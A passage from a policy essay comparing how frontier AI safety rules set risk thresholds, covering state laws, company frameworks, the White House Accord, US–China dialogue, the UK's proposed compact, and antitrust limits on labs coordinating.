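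| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Each company | Yes |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump and the heads of six companies | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | Each company | No |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and warn each other of incidents | Each government | No |

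None of these requires the parties to share an attitude to risk or to reach the same conclusion about a particular AI model. The state laws are shared rules, but they mostly concern procedure. The Seoul commitments and the Accord resemble shared rules, but a company can abandon them without a legal penalty.

### Common procedures and private limits

The companies agreed in Seoul to set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors" (quoted in Newman and colleagues), but each company largely chooses whom to trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

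The ministerial statement, issued by 27 nations and the EU according to Jackson and colleagues, was more ambitious because shared thresholds would have set a common limit. Governments planned to discuss proposals at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Companies can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for each risk, justify them, and leave a margin for error. Two companies could still choose different thresholds, such as 1% and 0.1%, if both gave good enough reasons.

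The Code suits AI better than the WTO's food rules would, because it makes companies justify the risk they accept instead of making governments justify strict rules.

But the justifications will be hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is. Two companies with the same model and the same risk tolerance could therefore report different levels of risk, and one might release the model while the other held it back.

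### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures, as did the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. These figures have become a focal point, as 2°C has in climate policy.

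They define how severe an incident must be but set no limit on its probability. The word "material" excludes negligible risks but leaves open whether a one in 1,000 chance is negligible. A developer that accepts a one in 1,000 chance of such an incident and one that accepts no more than one in 100,000 could both comply, provided each follows its own framework.

Companies also disagree with the states, and with each other, about severity. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people and cost $2 billion would count as a catastrophe in California and at xAI but be far below OpenAI's threshold.

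California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, so a single fine can't exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also avoid violations by promising very little. A promise that it "may consider" pausing, for example, is almost impossible to break. The law therefore puts the most pressure on the companies that made the most precise promises, and gives other companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

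Illinois has a law on auditing AI developers. Audits can show whether a company did what it said it would, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. But if the company's own framework is vague, checking the company against it won't show how much risk the company was willing to accept.

It is also uncertain how long states can keep setting such rules. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan federal bill, would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an explanation under which more protective state laws would survive. The federal standard would then be a minimum that states could exceed. If that reading does not hold, cautious states would have to give up their stricter rules. In June, 203 state lawmakers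 from 42 states had signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a different draft.

### How much risk companies say they would accept

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, mostly for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it dealt with in an exemplary way. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

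| | Overall score | Score for stating a risk tolerance | How the framework describes the harm to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Under 10% | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
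| Google DeepMind | 20% | Under 10% | "Severe harm", without a definition |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion |

The median overall score was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

None of the frameworks' risk tolerances combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm but does not say how unlikely it must be. None of the companies documented how it set its tolerance, and hardly any mentioned outside advice. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues its own aims, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

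These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its framework. A draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

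The results also depend on what the scorers value. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% because it assessed more than the company's framework. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The assessment covered the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

The Future of Life Institute compared five AI safety frameworks. It found that Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some biological and chemical capabilities, and that OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen its thresholds. xAI had numerical limits but had not linked them to particular safeguards or to any scenario in which people come to harm, so even a precise limit can fail to show how much risk a company accepts.

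The sceptical argument relies on the assumption that companies' attitudes to risk lead them to different thresholds. Companies' frameworks differ a great deal, but nobody can tell from them whether the companies have different attitudes to risk, because a company that publishes no probability could be extremely cautious, reckless or undecided.

### Signing one text for different reasons

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

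They had quite different reasons, according to their published comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, mainly wanted people to recognise the need for coordination, and would rather the labs designed the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

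This agreement differs from the spurious unanimity of the two rivals who each expected the other to be stopped. Achiam, Sawyer and Schulman could all be right at once. Each could accept the others' worries and still sign, because signing meant supporting the development of brakes without agreeing on when to use them. Suppose that developing the brakes has a downside of 0.1 and that having them in an emergency has a benefit of 5, measured on the same scale. Anyone who puts the chance of an emergency above 2% should then want them, so people who put it at 5% and at 60% can sign together, although they will disagree later when somebody proposes to slow down.

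On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Later that month, Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Accord left room for future regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures such as audits, and Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing". Amodei can regard the Accord as a step towards the federal law he wants, and Trump can regard it as a substitute for one, but their agreement will last only until Congress takes up a bill.

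The auditors' work may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because the reasons for their behavior are harder to understand.

### International agreements from easiest to hardest

In his September essay, Amodei ranked the agreements that the United States and its adversaries might reach by how difficult they would be. The Los Angeles Times set out his ranking, from the most feasible to the least:

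| Possible agreement | Closest thing to it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons | A spoken US–China understanding about military decisions |
| Test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | A US–China plan to compare testing methods, and British work on technical standards |
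| Limit the speed at which AI improves itself | Proposals for US law |
| Substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, or pause it | A bill in the US Congress |

The first agreement is easiest because helping somebody make a biological weapon has almost no legitimate benefit. In the example with −99 for a catastrophe, if success were worth +0.001 instead of +1, the risk-neutral threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.001%. An actor with the risk function √*x* would stop at about 0.002%, and one with *x*⁵ at about 0.0002%. All three would refuse a project with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, though they would have accepted it if success were worth +1. When there is little to gain, people with very different attitudes to risk reach the same judgement. The later agreements on the list would restrict things that people have good reasons to want, so attitudes and beliefs make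 more difference.

The United States and China took a small step in September, when Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing announced the same two measures but used "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

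The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement is therefore at most a shared judgement. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 on the narrower point that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

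Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that it needs detail. He said that unless the parties define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human who approves every recommendation is "involved" in the decision but may be exercising little judgement.

Britain hopes to get a broader group to sign something in writing. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to broker a global deal and to act as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

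- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Nobody has signed the compact, and its guardrails set aims but no thresholds. The aims are broad enough that both bold and cautious governments could accept them. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which will show whether the aims can be turned into something inspectors can measure.

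Leaders would not sign until a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. The institute had advised him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was "highly uncertain". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Because the odds are unknown, governments that accept this warning can still respond to it differently if some dislike unknown odds more than others.

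### Bans, and objections to any limit

Some people want limits that apply whatever the benefits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable however well they are managed. Governments will miss the deadline, since even Britain's compact is planned for eleven months after it.

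The bill from Sanders and Casar would go furthest, by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on the day Amodei published his legislative proposals. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So by his own account he disagrees with Casar about the facts and about what rivals would do, and he doesn't claim to be more willing to take risks.

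Berkowitz reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, which also limits his own proposal. If that lead were six months, and each generation of models had to wait an extra 90 days, an unrestricted rival would catch up after two generations. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued against slowing down at all because of the danger of being overtaken. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were an attempt to capture the regulators.

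Trump has objected to limits on AI. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this remark with Burnham's plan. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. His administration has also opposed state laws. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill then died.

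"Almost completely good" is a claim about how likely and how serious the harms are. Fear of losing to China rests on a belief about what would happen without an agreement, or if only one side kept it. Neither of these reasons is an attitude to risk, though politicians don't always state their real reasons. If these are their real reasons, evidence could weaken them, for example if reports through the incident channel showed that China faced the same problems and was responding to them.

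Congress may change before the president does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November's elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This shows that people care about the subject, but the poll doesn't distinguish voters worried about electricity prices from those worried about extinction. Lau and colleagues think states may act sooner than Congress.

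### What antitrust law lets labs agree on

If governments don't set a common limit, competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree on one themselves. Amodei thinks some of the coordination that would slow AI most is "legally challenging" and needs government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce.

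A good motive is not a defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that anyone who wants an exception for a particular industry has to persuade Congress. Companies have also been sued over alleged agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

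Labs can still do a good deal together:

- Each company may adopt a strict threshold on its own, publish it, and hope that others follow. The Seoul commitments mostly work this way.
- Companies may usually develop common safety tests and share information about dangers. Courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition, so the companies have to avoid using it to exclude rivals or exchange commercial plans.
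- They may jointly lobby the government for a legal limit, even one that would reduce competition, and may obey it once it is law.

An agreement among the leading labs to stop training at a certain perplexity, or to release no new model for 90 days, would be much riskier. It would look like competitors restricting output, and a court might not accept that preventing a catastrophe justified it. The labs could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intended to sue, but a customer or a smaller rival could still sue. An agreement to pause if danger were proven might fare better in court than a general slowdown, though nobody could be sure in advance.

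Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about using outside evaluators or adopting stricter internal rules, but the exemption matters for limits that each company would accept only if its rivals did too. Gomez of Cohere opposes an exemption because he objects to a few powerful labs setting the pace. His objection wouldn't apply to a limit that Congress imposed on all the labs, and they wouldn't need an exemption to follow it.
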